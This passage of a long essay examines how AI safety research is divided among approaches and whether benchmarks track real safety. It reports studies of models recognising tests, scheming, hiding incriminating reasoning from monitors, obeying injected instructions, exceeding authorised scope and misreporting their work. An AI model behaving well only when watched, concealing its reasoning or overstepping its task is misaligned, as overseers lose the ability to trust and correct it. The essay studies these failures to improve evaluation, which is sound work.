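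Hendrycks and Woodside thought the field had already concentrated too heavily on one approach once before. A few of the first safety researchers believed that reinforcement learning was the most likely route to AGI, and for years the field put a very large share of its effort there. These researchers encouraged people working on other kinds of deep learning to switch, because they saw reinforcement learning as the more general framework. Meanwhile, most machine learning researchers concentrated on the other kinds, which by 2022 looked at least as promising. Hendrycks and Woodside say the field could readily have avoided this by diversifying. That is easier to say in hindsight, but they are right that the field's choice depended on the judgement of very few people.

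Part of their case is that safety depends on many things at once:

P(good outcome) ≈ P(a method works) × P(developers can afford it) × P(developers use it)

If any one of these is close to zero, improving the others achieves almost nothing. This is a good reason to fund work on companies' safety culture as well as on technical methods. It doesn't show that a funder should support two rival methods for the same job, because only one of them has to work.

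Their argument about uncertainty does apply to rival methods. They expect a few projects to account for most of a portfolio's impact but doubt that anyone can identify those projects in advance, so they recommend a few big bets and many small ones. They also think that problems become disproportionately harder to fix the longer people neglect them. They add that researchers who accept a portfolio can start work without first winning an argument about, say, how suddenly AI will advance. They don't think diversification justifies funding everything, however, because some ideas that people present as safety research have no real connection to the problem.

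### Where the comparison with investing fails

Hendrycks and Woodside supported their advice to diversify with a well-known principle from finance, that investors shouldn't put everything into the option with the highest expected value. A reader who worked on interpretability thought the comparison was mistaken, because investors diversify to reduce variance and will accept a somewhat lower expected return to do so. People working on AI safety want to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible, so they have no reason to accept a higher chance of one in return for less variance.

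The mathematics supports the reader. If the only outcomes are success and failure, and success has probability *p*, then:

variance = *p*(1 − *p*)

The variance depends only on *p*, so it can't be reduced without changing *p*. While *p* is below one half, making success more likely increases the variance.

The reader thought the case for a portfolio had to rest on other considerations. One is whether each extra person on an approach adds less than the one before. Another is comparative advantage, since people are much better at some kinds of research than others. The reader, for example, reported being far more productive at interpretability than at anything else they had tried. A third is the value of information, because work on a neglected approach may show others that it deserves more attention.

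None of these clearly favours spreading out. Research is very hard to do alone, so the first few people on an approach probably make each other more productive. The field was also tiny compared with machine learning, and it wasn't obvious that any part of it had reached diminishing returns. The reader raised the possibility that alignment work reduces the risk only once it is fully mature, in which case everyone should work on the path most likely to lead to AGI. The reader still probably favoured a diverse portfolio, mainly for the information it would produce.

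### A hundred researchers and two approaches

An invented example shows how much each consideration matters. Suppose there are 100 researchers and two approaches to the same problem, and that only one approach has to succeed. With *n* people, an approach succeeds with probability:

*p*(*n*) = *q*(1 − e^(−*n*/40))

Here *q* is the best chance the approach could have, however many people worked on it. It is 0.3 for the first approach and 0.2 for the second. The rest of the formula describes diminishing returns. An approach with 40 people has about 63% of its best chance, and one with 100 people has about 92%.

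| How the 100 researchers divide | Relation between the approaches | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All on the first | Any | 27.5% |
| 50 on each | Independent | 32.6% |
| 60 on the first, 40 on the second | Independent | 33.0% |
| 50 on each | Second succeeds only where the first does | 21.4% |
| 50 on each | Independent, but each needs 80 people to have any chance | 0% |

When the approaches are independent, the even split does better than putting everyone on the first approach, even though the second is clearly worse and nobody in the example cares about variance. Returns diminish, so when all 100 people are on the first approach, moving one of them to the second loses about 0.06 percentage points and gains about 0.36. The exact split matters much less than splitting at all, since the best split is only 0.4 points better than an even one.

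The advantage disappears if the approaches tend to succeed and fail together. If the second succeeds only where the first does, the 50 people working on it add nothing. Between these extremes, the even split is better than concentration as long as the first approach would succeed in fewer than 57% of the cases where the second does. The best partner for an approach is one that succeeds only where that approach fails, which would raise the even split's chance of success to 35.7%. Negative correlation therefore seems to strengthen the case for diversifying across rival approaches, although Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that people can diversify so long as the answers to the field's big open questions aren't highly negatively correlated. The calculation supports Krakovna's focus on assumptions, since two approaches that rely on opposite assumptions are unlikely to fail together.

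Comparative advantage can strengthen or weaken the case for splitting. If the 50 people on the second approach were only half as productive there as they would have been on the first, the even split would give 28.7%, hardly better than concentration. If they already preferred the second approach and were good at it, splitting would look better than it does in the table.

Better information would raise the chance of success more than any of these adjustments. Suppose a quick, free and perfectly reliable test could show whether the first approach is sound before anyone commits to it. All 100 people could then work on the first approach if it passed and on the second if it failed, and the chance of success would be 40.4%. No such test exists for alignment, but the comparison suggests that funders should consider how much they will learn from a grant as well as whether the project will succeed,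 and that a portfolio wastes much of its potential if its members never give up on an approach.

The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for supporters of a portfolio. If an approach is worthless below a certain level of effort, spreading people evenly across approaches can guarantee failure. The field should then either concentrate on fewer approaches or find more people. Google DeepMind's preference for methods that show results within weeks implies fairly small thresholds. Gao's plan to build interpretable models of increasing size implies a much larger one, as does the reader's suggestion that only mature alignment work helps. People who disagree about these thresholds will disagree about portfolios even if they agree on how promising each approach is.

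### Whether researchers spread out by themselves

No one can assign alignment researchers to approaches as the example does. Philosophers of science have asked whether scientists who choose their own approaches will divide the work sensibly.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagined a community of scientists with two methods for finding the structure of a very important molecule. Each method's chance of success depends on how many people use it. A ruler who wanted the community to succeed would often put some people on the less promising method, for the same reason as in the example. But if the scientists cared only about the truth, and each chose the method more likely to work, they would all choose the same one.

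Kitcher's surprising suggestion was that less noble motives could fix this. A scientist who wants the credit for a discovery will think about how many people they would have to share it with. With *N* scientists in total, joining the first method is attractive when:

*p*₁(*n*)/*n* > *p*₂(*N* − *n*)/(*N* − *n*)

In the example above, with independent approaches, researchers who reasoned this way would stop switching when 70 were on the first approach and 30 on the second. Acting on ambition, they would then have a 32.7% chance of success, very close to the best that a perfectly informed planner could achieve.

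Michael Strevens developed this idea in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which tries to explain why scientists give all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, even if a rival makes it only a few days later. He argued that society gains very little from the second discovery, so it makes sense to reward only the first. The rule also draws more scientists to the most promising project than would join it if every success earned a reward.

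Both arguments are harder to apply to alignment. Nobody can check an alignment method the way chemists can check a molecule's structure, so alignment researchers win credit for things that other people can recognise, such as publications and benchmark results. Competition for this credit would spread people over the approaches that produce recognisable results, which is close to what Wentworth complains about. A second success is also worth more in alignment than Strevens's argument assumes. If developers rely on one method and it proves flawed, another that works differently would be useful.

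Kitcher and Strevens also assume that scientists know how promising each approach is. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon dropped this assumption in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). They represented a research topic as a large grid in which each square is an approach, meaning a combination of question, instruments, methods and background theory. The height of a square represents how significant the findings from that approach would be. The grid is flat except for two hills. The simulated scientists start in random places and can see only the squares next to them.

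Some of these scientists ignore everyone else and climb whenever they find higher ground. Followers prefer neighbouring approaches that others have already tried with good results, while mavericks avoid what others have tried. In the simulations, mavericks found the significant approaches much more efficiently than followers. Adding a few mavericks to a group of followers improved the whole group, because the followers had better examples to copy. A population of only mavericks did best.

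Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson (2015) found errors behind the original conclusions of Weisberg and Muldoon's model. They argued that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best strategy, and that Weisberg and Muldoon had not shown any benefit from dividing the work between different types of scientist. They also extended the model to more complicated landscapes, where learning from others was less useful. Johanna Thoma (2015) objected that if mavericks do best alone, the model contains no division of labour to explain. She attributed this to unrealistic assumptions, particularly about how little the scientists could see and how slowly they could move. In her own version, a mixture of explorers and followers did better, as long as the scientists weren't too inflexible.

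In the landscape models, the proportion of mavericks a field needs depends on how easily researchers can see distant work and move to it, so the models don't establish a single right proportion. An alignment researcher can read about a new approach the day it appears but may need years to become good at it, and the models' results differ depending on which of these matters more. Kevin Zollman's related work on how long scientists should persist with a theory adds that ready access to everyone's results can be harmful if it makes a community agree too soon.

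### Where the people are

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is the most detailed survey of what alignment researchers work on. It sorts about 800 papers and posts into roughly 70 research agendas and, for most agendas, estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), counting two half-time researchers as one.

| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (adjusting models by training on their outputs) | more than 500 |
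| Reverse engineering of networks | 100–200 |
| Tests of models' capabilities | more than 100 |
| Sparse autoencoders and related methods | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 10–100 |
| Control (getting useful work safely from untrusted models) | 5–50 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Heuristic explanations (ARC's agenda) | 1–10 |
| The learning-theoretic agenda | 3 |

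These numbers are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, aren't specialists in most of the subjects, and used only public information. The same person can appear under several agendas, so the figures can't be added up. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, one of the organisations reviewed, reported that its entry linked to real papers but gave them invented titles. The reviewers also say they mostly capture work that has already produced something readable, so they probably undercount early and obscure ideas, the ones a supporter of portfolios would most like to know about.

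Even so, the imbalance is too large to be an artefact. Iterative alignment has at least fifty times as many people as natural abstractions or ARC's agenda, and it relies on unusually many hopeful assumptions. According to Arb Research, its supporters expect AI to advance smoothly, dangerous abilities to be harder to develop than alignment, and models to be unable to deceive people successfully at the first attempt. The work may be worth the effort if those assumptions hold. But by Krakovna's standard, the field covers the space unevenly, because very few people work on the parts where these assumptions fail.

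The example with 100 researchers suggests only that the next person will usually add more to a small agenda than to a large one, if the two are roughly equally promising and a few people are enough to make progress. It doesn't show that the small agendas should be as large as the big one. Companies employ most of the people who do iterative alignment, because the work also makes their products more useful, and no safety funder could reassign them. Some theoretical work may also need only a handful of people.

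The figures can also be read for or against Google DeepMind's claim that too many people do curiosity-driven interpretability, depending on how researchers are classified. Reverse engineering has roughly three times as many people as pragmatic interpretability, which seems to support the claim. But Arb Research lists steering and the monitoring of concepts inside models separately, with up to 100 people each, and many of those researchers are doing what Google DeepMind recommends, so counting them as pragmatic could reverse the conclusion.

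A field can have dozens of methods and still have only a few dozen people working on one of its main problems. The review's companion website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), groups the agendas by the problem they could help to solve, using a list of core problems by the British programme director David Dalrymple. By the reviewers' best guess, 24 agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 address corrigibility, which Soares considers central. Those six are also small. The five with staffing estimates have between 13 and 45 people in total.

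Another tally from 2025 counted people at specialist organisations instead, and found about 620 doing technical work at 68 organisations. It listed about 120 under interpretability and 8 under agent foundations, after removing MIRI's former technical team. This count is no more precise than the other one. It listed all of Anthropic's 40 safety researchers under interpretability, and a researcher at one university centre said the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the tally. It also included only 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind, so it left out most of those whom Arb Research counts under iterative alignment. Whether the field looks concentrated depends a good deal on whether ordinary work on making commercial models behave well counts as alignment research.

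The field is growing by about 20% a year, according to both sources, so it can also change its mix of approaches through new researchers, without asking anyone to switch. A 2026 estimate is that AI safety research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates this year, several times the number of people in the tally. Most of them won't find research jobs in the field. But fellows usually learn their supervisors' methods, so the people who choose the supervisors may have more influence over the future portfolio than any funder who tries to persuade established researchers to change direction.

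Nobody seems to have a reliable total for how much money each approach receives. Arb Research's review doesn't try to provide one, but its entries list funders. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is listed as a supporter of more than twenty agendas and also paid for the review. Its grants cover work based on very different assumptions, but one organisation chose them all. If its staff share a blind spot, the agendas they support will probably share it too, however varied they look. Inside the AI companies the choice is narrower still, since safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of the five large companies in the review.

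### Three ways to write a call for proposals

Funders influence the portfolio by how they describe what they want, even before they read any applications. Three recent examples differ in what they specify in advance.

Coefficient Giving's request for proposals in early 2025 offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. Some areas were problems, such as models that pretend to be aligned during training. Others were methods, such as monitoring a model's activations, or studying a model's internals to estimate how often it will misbehave, which is close to ARC's programme. The funder marked the areas it most wanted to support and left room for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. Applicants began with a short expression of interest, so submitting an unusual idea took little work.

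This is a portfolio in the ordinary sense. Nobody has to decide whether problems or methods should come first, and it can support a theorist and an experimenter who think each other's work is pointless. But the funder still had to draw up the list, which, like Krakovna's, was limited to what its writers could think of. A researcher whose idea fell outside the other areas had to present it as a moonshot.

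The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with an international group of partners and more than £15 million. The project starts from two questions: how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The institute breaks these down into questions for particular disciplines, including complexity theory, game theory, learning theory and cognitive science. Specialists can apply without having worked on AI safety before. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million and its first 60 projects had been chosen.

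The Alignment Project sets the outcomes it wants and leaves the methods open. It increases diversity by bringing in people with different training, who are less likely to share the field's usual assumptions. The risk is that a complexity theorist, for example, will prove an interesting theorem that has little to do with AI. The institute tries to prevent this by writing the research questions itself, so the newcomers inherit its view of which questions matter. Someone like Soares would want to examine those questions before being reassured by the variety of people working on them.

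The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British government body, built its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme around one method, which Dalrymple designed. People would write a mathematical model of some part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and a precise specification of what counts as safe. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, with a proof or a numerical guarantee that the proposal meets the specification. A "gatekeeper" would let through only the proposals that pass. Arb Research classes this as guaranteed-safe AI and notes that it is meant to work even in the worst case, where the AI system is trying to deceive people.

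The programme funds many teams to work on different parts of one method. Some develop the mathematics and software for writing models and specifications, while others work on the AI or on applications. The method works only if all the parts do, so their probabilities of success multiply. Spreading the same money over five rival methods might have left each with a missing part. This case corresponds to the last row of the table, where concentration is the only way to have any chance of success. A programme like this makes sense for a funder who believes that the threshold is high and that nobody else will pay to reach it.

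Safeguarded AI is a narrow programme, but Arb Research also lists ARIA as a supporter of the learning-theoretic agenda and of Yoshua Bengio's work on AI systems that explain the world without acting in it. The programme also adds variety to the field, because few other people are working on formal guarantees at this scale. Kitcher's ruler would want some funders to fund narrow programmes like this one, provided that they didn't all choose the same method.

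A lower estimate of AI risk could be a reason for ARIA to change its mind about funding formal guarantees. Such guarantees are most valuable if ordinary training can't make AI systems safe, and Dalrymple himself now thinks extinction much less likely than he once did. If he is right, his method is less likely to be needed. A funder who trusted his new estimate might reasonably move some money elsewhere, although even the lower risk would justify paying somebody to prepare for it.

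## Whether today's measurements track the outcome that matters

A funder relies on measurements of current models when it moves money away from formal guarantees because AI looks less dangerous than it did. So does a company that releases a model after it passes a safety test, and a researcher who drops a method because it lost to a baseline. If those measurements don't track what they are supposed to track, each of them can follow a sensible procedure and still make a bad decision.

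### A lie detector that scores 95%

Take again the lie detector that only notices when a model openly admits to lying. Suppose it catches every explicit lie of this kind and no others. Researchers try it on a test in which 95% of the lies are explicit, and it scores 95%. In real use only 10% of the lies are explicit, so it catches 10%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Let *s* be the share of lies that are explicit, *e* the share of explicit lies that a detector catches, and *t* the share of other lies that it catches. Then:

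score = *s e* + (1 − *s*) *t*

On the test, a one-point gain in *e* raises the score 19 times as much as a one-point gain in *t*. Researchers who want a better test score will therefore put nearly all their effort into detecting explicit lies, even though *t* matters nine times as much as *e* in use. A rival detector that catches 80% of both kinds would score 80% on the test and catch 80% of lies in use, but anyone choosing by the test score would reject it.

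The test differed from real use from the start. Goodhart's law describes a further problem, which arose when people began using the score to choose and improve detectors. The problem gets worse if developers also train the model not to set off the detector. Of 1,000 lies in real use, the detector would originally have flagged 100. If training removes only those 100, the detector flags nothing while 900 lies remain.

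A researcher who reported *e* and *t* separately would notice the problem at once. But someone must first have thought to distinguish explicit lies from other lies, and a capable model may lie in ways that nobody has thought to test for.

### Method-led measures are proxies too

Researchers who develop one method for years aren't chasing a safety score, but their own measures can fail in the same way. For an autoencoder, the usual measure is how much of the variation in the activations *h* its output *ĥ* recovers:

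share recovered = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. This formula weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, regardless of its importance. If the direction that marks deception accounts for 1% of the variation, an autoencoder could lose it completely and still recover 99% of the variation.

Gao's test of explanations has a similar weakness. It checks how well the network performs when predicted values replace the real ones. A behaviour that appears on one input in a million barely affects average performance, so an explanation can omit it and still pass.

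| View | How it measures progress | How soon feedback comes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-led | Scores on proxy tasks, compared with simple baselines | Usually days or weeks | The task differs from the real problem, or the model recognises the test |
| Method-led | Reconstruction error, tests of circuits, predictions from an explanation | Quickly for one experiment, but perhaps decades for practical benefits | The explanation is accurate but unimportant, or leaves out the dangerous part |
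| Hardest part first | Arguments about whether a plan would solve the bottleneck if it succeeded | Criticism comes quickly, but confirmation may have to wait for a superintelligent system | The experts are wrong about the bottleneck and discount the evidence against them |
| Portfolio | How many reasonable assumptions the field covers, and with how many people | With each survey or round of grants | Approaches that look different share a blind spot, or a stalled one still counts as coverage |

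Quick feedback alone is a poor reason to prefer a measure. Reconstruction scores are available as soon as training ends, but they are among the least direct measures of the outcome.

### Safety scores and general ability

A safety benchmark is a poor guide for safety researchers if its scores rise whenever models become more capable, regardless of any safety work. In 2022, Hendrycks asked for evidence that safety gains weren't by-products of general progress, and he later proposed a way to check. Ren, Basart and colleagues carried out this check in *Safetywashing* (2024).

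They put the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability into a table *B*, with one row per model, and standardised each column. They then found PC₁, the direction along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. Each model's position along it is its capabilities score:

capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each benchmark's ranking and the ranking by score. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

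| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising superhuman AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get round safety training | −0.31 |
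| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding unethical behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general ability, so a company could train a larger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". More capable models tended to score better on tests of ethical knowledge but worse on MACHIAVELLI and sycophancy benchmarks, which test behaviour.

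Small choices in scoring can matter as much as the subject of the test. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]

The Brier score combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks when a model is nearly always right, so a more knowledgeable model gets a better score without being any better at judging its own uncertainty. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while a measure based on calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20.

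A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities can still be useful. Ren and colleagues suggest that if a real safety property improves as models improve, researchers can leave it alone and work on problems that will persist. The correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the improvement, because companies that can afford to train larger models may also do more safety training. These results also cover only models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3, which are far less capable than current systems.

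Ren and colleagues also argue that theory is a counterproductive guide to choosing safety problems. They list plausible arguments on both sides of questions such as whether truthfulness is distinct from accuracy, then show that for TruthfulQA the data favoured one side. Their evidence shows that people are bad at guessing which benchmarks track capability, but people like Soares make claims about systems that no benchmark covers.

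More recently, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) looked at AI agents, which use tools and take actions. It ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks.

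The headline score in R-Judge, called F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe has precision *π* and recall 1:

F1 = 2*π* / (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, *π* is 0.527, so this useless strategy scores 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

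Eighteen models completed three of the benchmarks, and each benchmark ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score, at 0.89 out of 1, but correctly identified only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge. Its high score may partly reflect a lack of skill, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. The benchmarks test different things, so these rankings don't discredit any of them, but a developer can't treat any one of them as a general safety score.

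AgentHarm scores were more encouraging, with a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreak prompts after the researchers adjusted for general knowledge. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests are about complying with harmful requests, so the result shows that AgentHarm meets a minimum requirement for a proxy, which is to predict a closely related test.

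The relation with capability was less clear than in 2024. Models with more general knowledge were better at ordinary customer-service tasks but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The latter correlation was −0.44 across 21 models, but shrank to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the comparison to 40. AgentHarm and R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 among the first seven models, but this apparent trade-off disappeared when the researchers had 18. Chance alone can produce such patterns in small groups. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18 models, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. An apparent trend among the latest half-dozen frontier models could therefore also be due to chance.

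*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveys 40 agent-safety benchmarks and finds that 34 run in a sandbox, an artificial environment cut off from real systems. In several of the benchmarks, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. A test that asks models to identify unsafe actions would miss this.

### Models that notice the test

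Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, can spoil even a well-designed test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes this problem. Apollo, which tests models for scheming, helped train OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to consult written rules against deceptive or covert actions. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of runs for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

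The models might have become less willing to scheme, or better at noticing when they were being evaluated. The share of samples in which they mentioned being evaluated rose after the training, from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. Further experiments on o3 confirmed that reasoning about being evaluated reduces covert actions.

These figures put a rough limit on how much awareness could explain, if both rates describe the same runs and awareness matters only when the model writes it down. For o3, awareness could explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points by which covert actions fell, or about a third. For o4-mini, the limit is 5.5 of 8.4 points, or about two thirds. On these assumptions, the training would also have changed something else. But the second assumption is doubtful, because Anthropic's tool for translating activations has since detected signs of suspicion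 in models that wrote nothing about it.

Models can also learn to notice tests without anti-scheming training. In an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only at capabilities, the share of samples in which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2.0% in an early version to 20.6% in a late one. If ordinary training has this effect, developers can't avoid the problem just by leaving out safety training.

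By the second half of 2026, evaluation awareness had become a standard concern in the documents companies publish with new models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and called it better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer described Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raised the possibility that it was behaving well in order to pass. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the commentator thezvi, reports that Google's model of that name was also much more aware of being evaluated than earlier Gemini models, with mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. In one case, Argon decided against tampering with a compiler because it would become a "famous example of a deceptive AI" in a research paper. That stated reason might not apply where the model expects nobody to write about what it does.

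OpenAI's next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra and scored about the same on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi sees the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder. That is possible, although the tests still revealed faults. For example, the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

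Developers have responded partly by making their tests more realistic. For OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, the company ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the same document reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the flagging relied even partly on that reasoning, the number of flags depends on two things:

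flags = misbehaviour × share that the monitor catches

Suppose Sol misbehaves 100 times and the monitor catches 80% of the cases, while Astra misbehaves 80 times and the monitor catches 50%. Flags would fall by half, from 80 to 40, but misbehaviour would fall by only a fifth. These numbers are invented, and Astra may be much better behaved than Sol. OpenAI concludes that researchers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

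The review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing any conclusions about alignment from counts of flags on everyday tasks. The objection is strongest for rare, strategic behaviour, which 54,000 ordinary coding tasks might never provoke. It is weaker for everyday faults, such as deleting files without permission, which are worth counting in their own right.

The most direct check compares a test with real use. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen did this for six OpenAI models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They matched a safety test about respecting warnings with comparable situations from anonymised Codex records. All six models did worse on the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

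A common worry is that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. These models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, but they often misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for part of an attack.

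A gap that varies by 27 points between models is harder to correct for than a constant one, and it can mislead anyone choosing between models, because the one with the lower test score may be better in use. The matching was approximate, and the study covered only six models. Still, it found a large error in a direction that few people had worried about, and only a comparison with real use could have found it.

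OpenAI also expects its tests to go out of date. Models can detect made-up data or inconsistent replies from a simulated tool, so newer models may recognise a test environment as artificial even if older ones did not. In addition to running fixed tests, the company now observes models during training and use, and gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for faults. Those agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records.

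Monitoring real use also has limits. Companies already track measures such as completed tasks and returning users, but *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) points out that these measures show whether a system meets the company's goals and don't confirm the claims about alignment that the company has based on its benchmarks.

Information from outside the standard tests sometimes changes an assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

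### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not meet its alignment standards. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking with the user, and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it reported its work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, though OpenAI did not say which ones.

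Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A company that measured only completed tasks might have seen the model as an improvement.

This is good evidence that outcome measures can change an expensive decision, and, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5, nobody needed a full explanation of the model first.

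It is much weaker evidence that the tests were right. OpenAI withheld the model, so nobody will find out how it would have behaved with the public, and Hsu and Arnesen's study suggests that a model can do worse in a test than in use. But a false alarm delays a release, whereas missing a real problem could do far more harm. A company can therefore reasonably hold a model back because of a test that would not be good enough to justify releasing it.

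Tests of the version that OpenAI did release also gave mixed results. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. According to Mint, the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Both results could be correct. Astra is much better at cyberattacks, so it may complete some that Sol would have failed at, and it may be more careful in ordinary work than in a simulated break-in. A single score for "staying within scope" would not show this difference.

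### Whether scores crowd out understanding

Some critics accept that a score can be useful for a decision like OpenAI's but object to running a research field by scores. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), the blogger yogesh described two scoreboards for interpretability, one for whether researchers learned something real about how a model works and another for whether they improved a chosen result, such as detecting deception. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to use both, but yogesh expects the second to take over because its numbers are easier for others to recognise.

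On this account, interpretability researchers do the extra work of dealing with a model's internals, then have to compete with people who just change the prompt. Work that loses to this simple baseline ends, even if it teaches researchers something. The remaining work may explain little even though it beats the baseline.

His main example is the natural language autoencoder, which he thinks may fail by both standards. Researchers can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of a description, so the method doesn't give a mechanistic explanation. It could also describe reasoning that the activation doesn't contain, which is dangerous if someone uses it to monitor a model. He concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding how the model works or to improving the metric.

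The example only partly supports him. The tool's developers examined the descriptions themselves as well as the score, and the tool helped investigators find a hidden motivation. So a method that gives an incomplete explanation can still help on a task, although researchers should not mistake that help for understanding. The post offers no evidence about how often the second scoreboard has replaced the first. Arb Research's survey suggests it had not by late 2025, when reverse engineering was still one of the larger agendas.

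When an explanation predicts something new, a single experiment can test both whether researchers understand the model and whether that understanding is useful. Gao and colleagues ran such a test when they used their understanding of a circuit to make a prediction about long nested lists. Researchers could respond to yogesh's warning by asking for more predictions of this kind, without giving up measurement.

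Researchers can respond to the more general problem by changing the proxy when it stops working. In the lie detector example, they would replace the test full of explicit lies with one containing more strategic ones. The two-week projects that Google DeepMind recommends make this easier, since no one's career depends on the old test. But a team that changes its proxy whenever its method does badly can make any method look successful, so it should explain why the old test was flawed before it sees the results on the new one.

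Google DeepMind also advises researchers to attack their own tests regularly. For the lie detector, someone would try to write lies that it misses or find a trivial strategy that scores well, such as answering "lie" every time. Wang and colleagues exposed the problem with R-Judge's F1 score this way, with almost no effort. A reviewer who broadly agrees with Google DeepMind's approach still thinks the team hasn't resolved the main difficulty, which is how researchers can tell that a proxy has stopped tracking its North Star before they waste months on it.

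Held-out tests help show whether a measurement tracks the outcome that matters. Researchers set these tests aside while developing a method and look at the results only at the end. If a lie detector scores 95% on the original test and 10% on a held-out collection with few explicit lies, its developers know they have a problem. The held-out tests need to differ from the original in ways that matter, as Apollo's 26 evaluations did, because the detector would just score 95% again on more examples of the same kind. Held-out tests also become less useful each time a team looks at the results and revises its method, because the team is then partly optimising for those tests.

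None of these remedies would have revealed the gap that Hsu and Arnesen found, because each compares one test with another.

### What a successful prediction would look like

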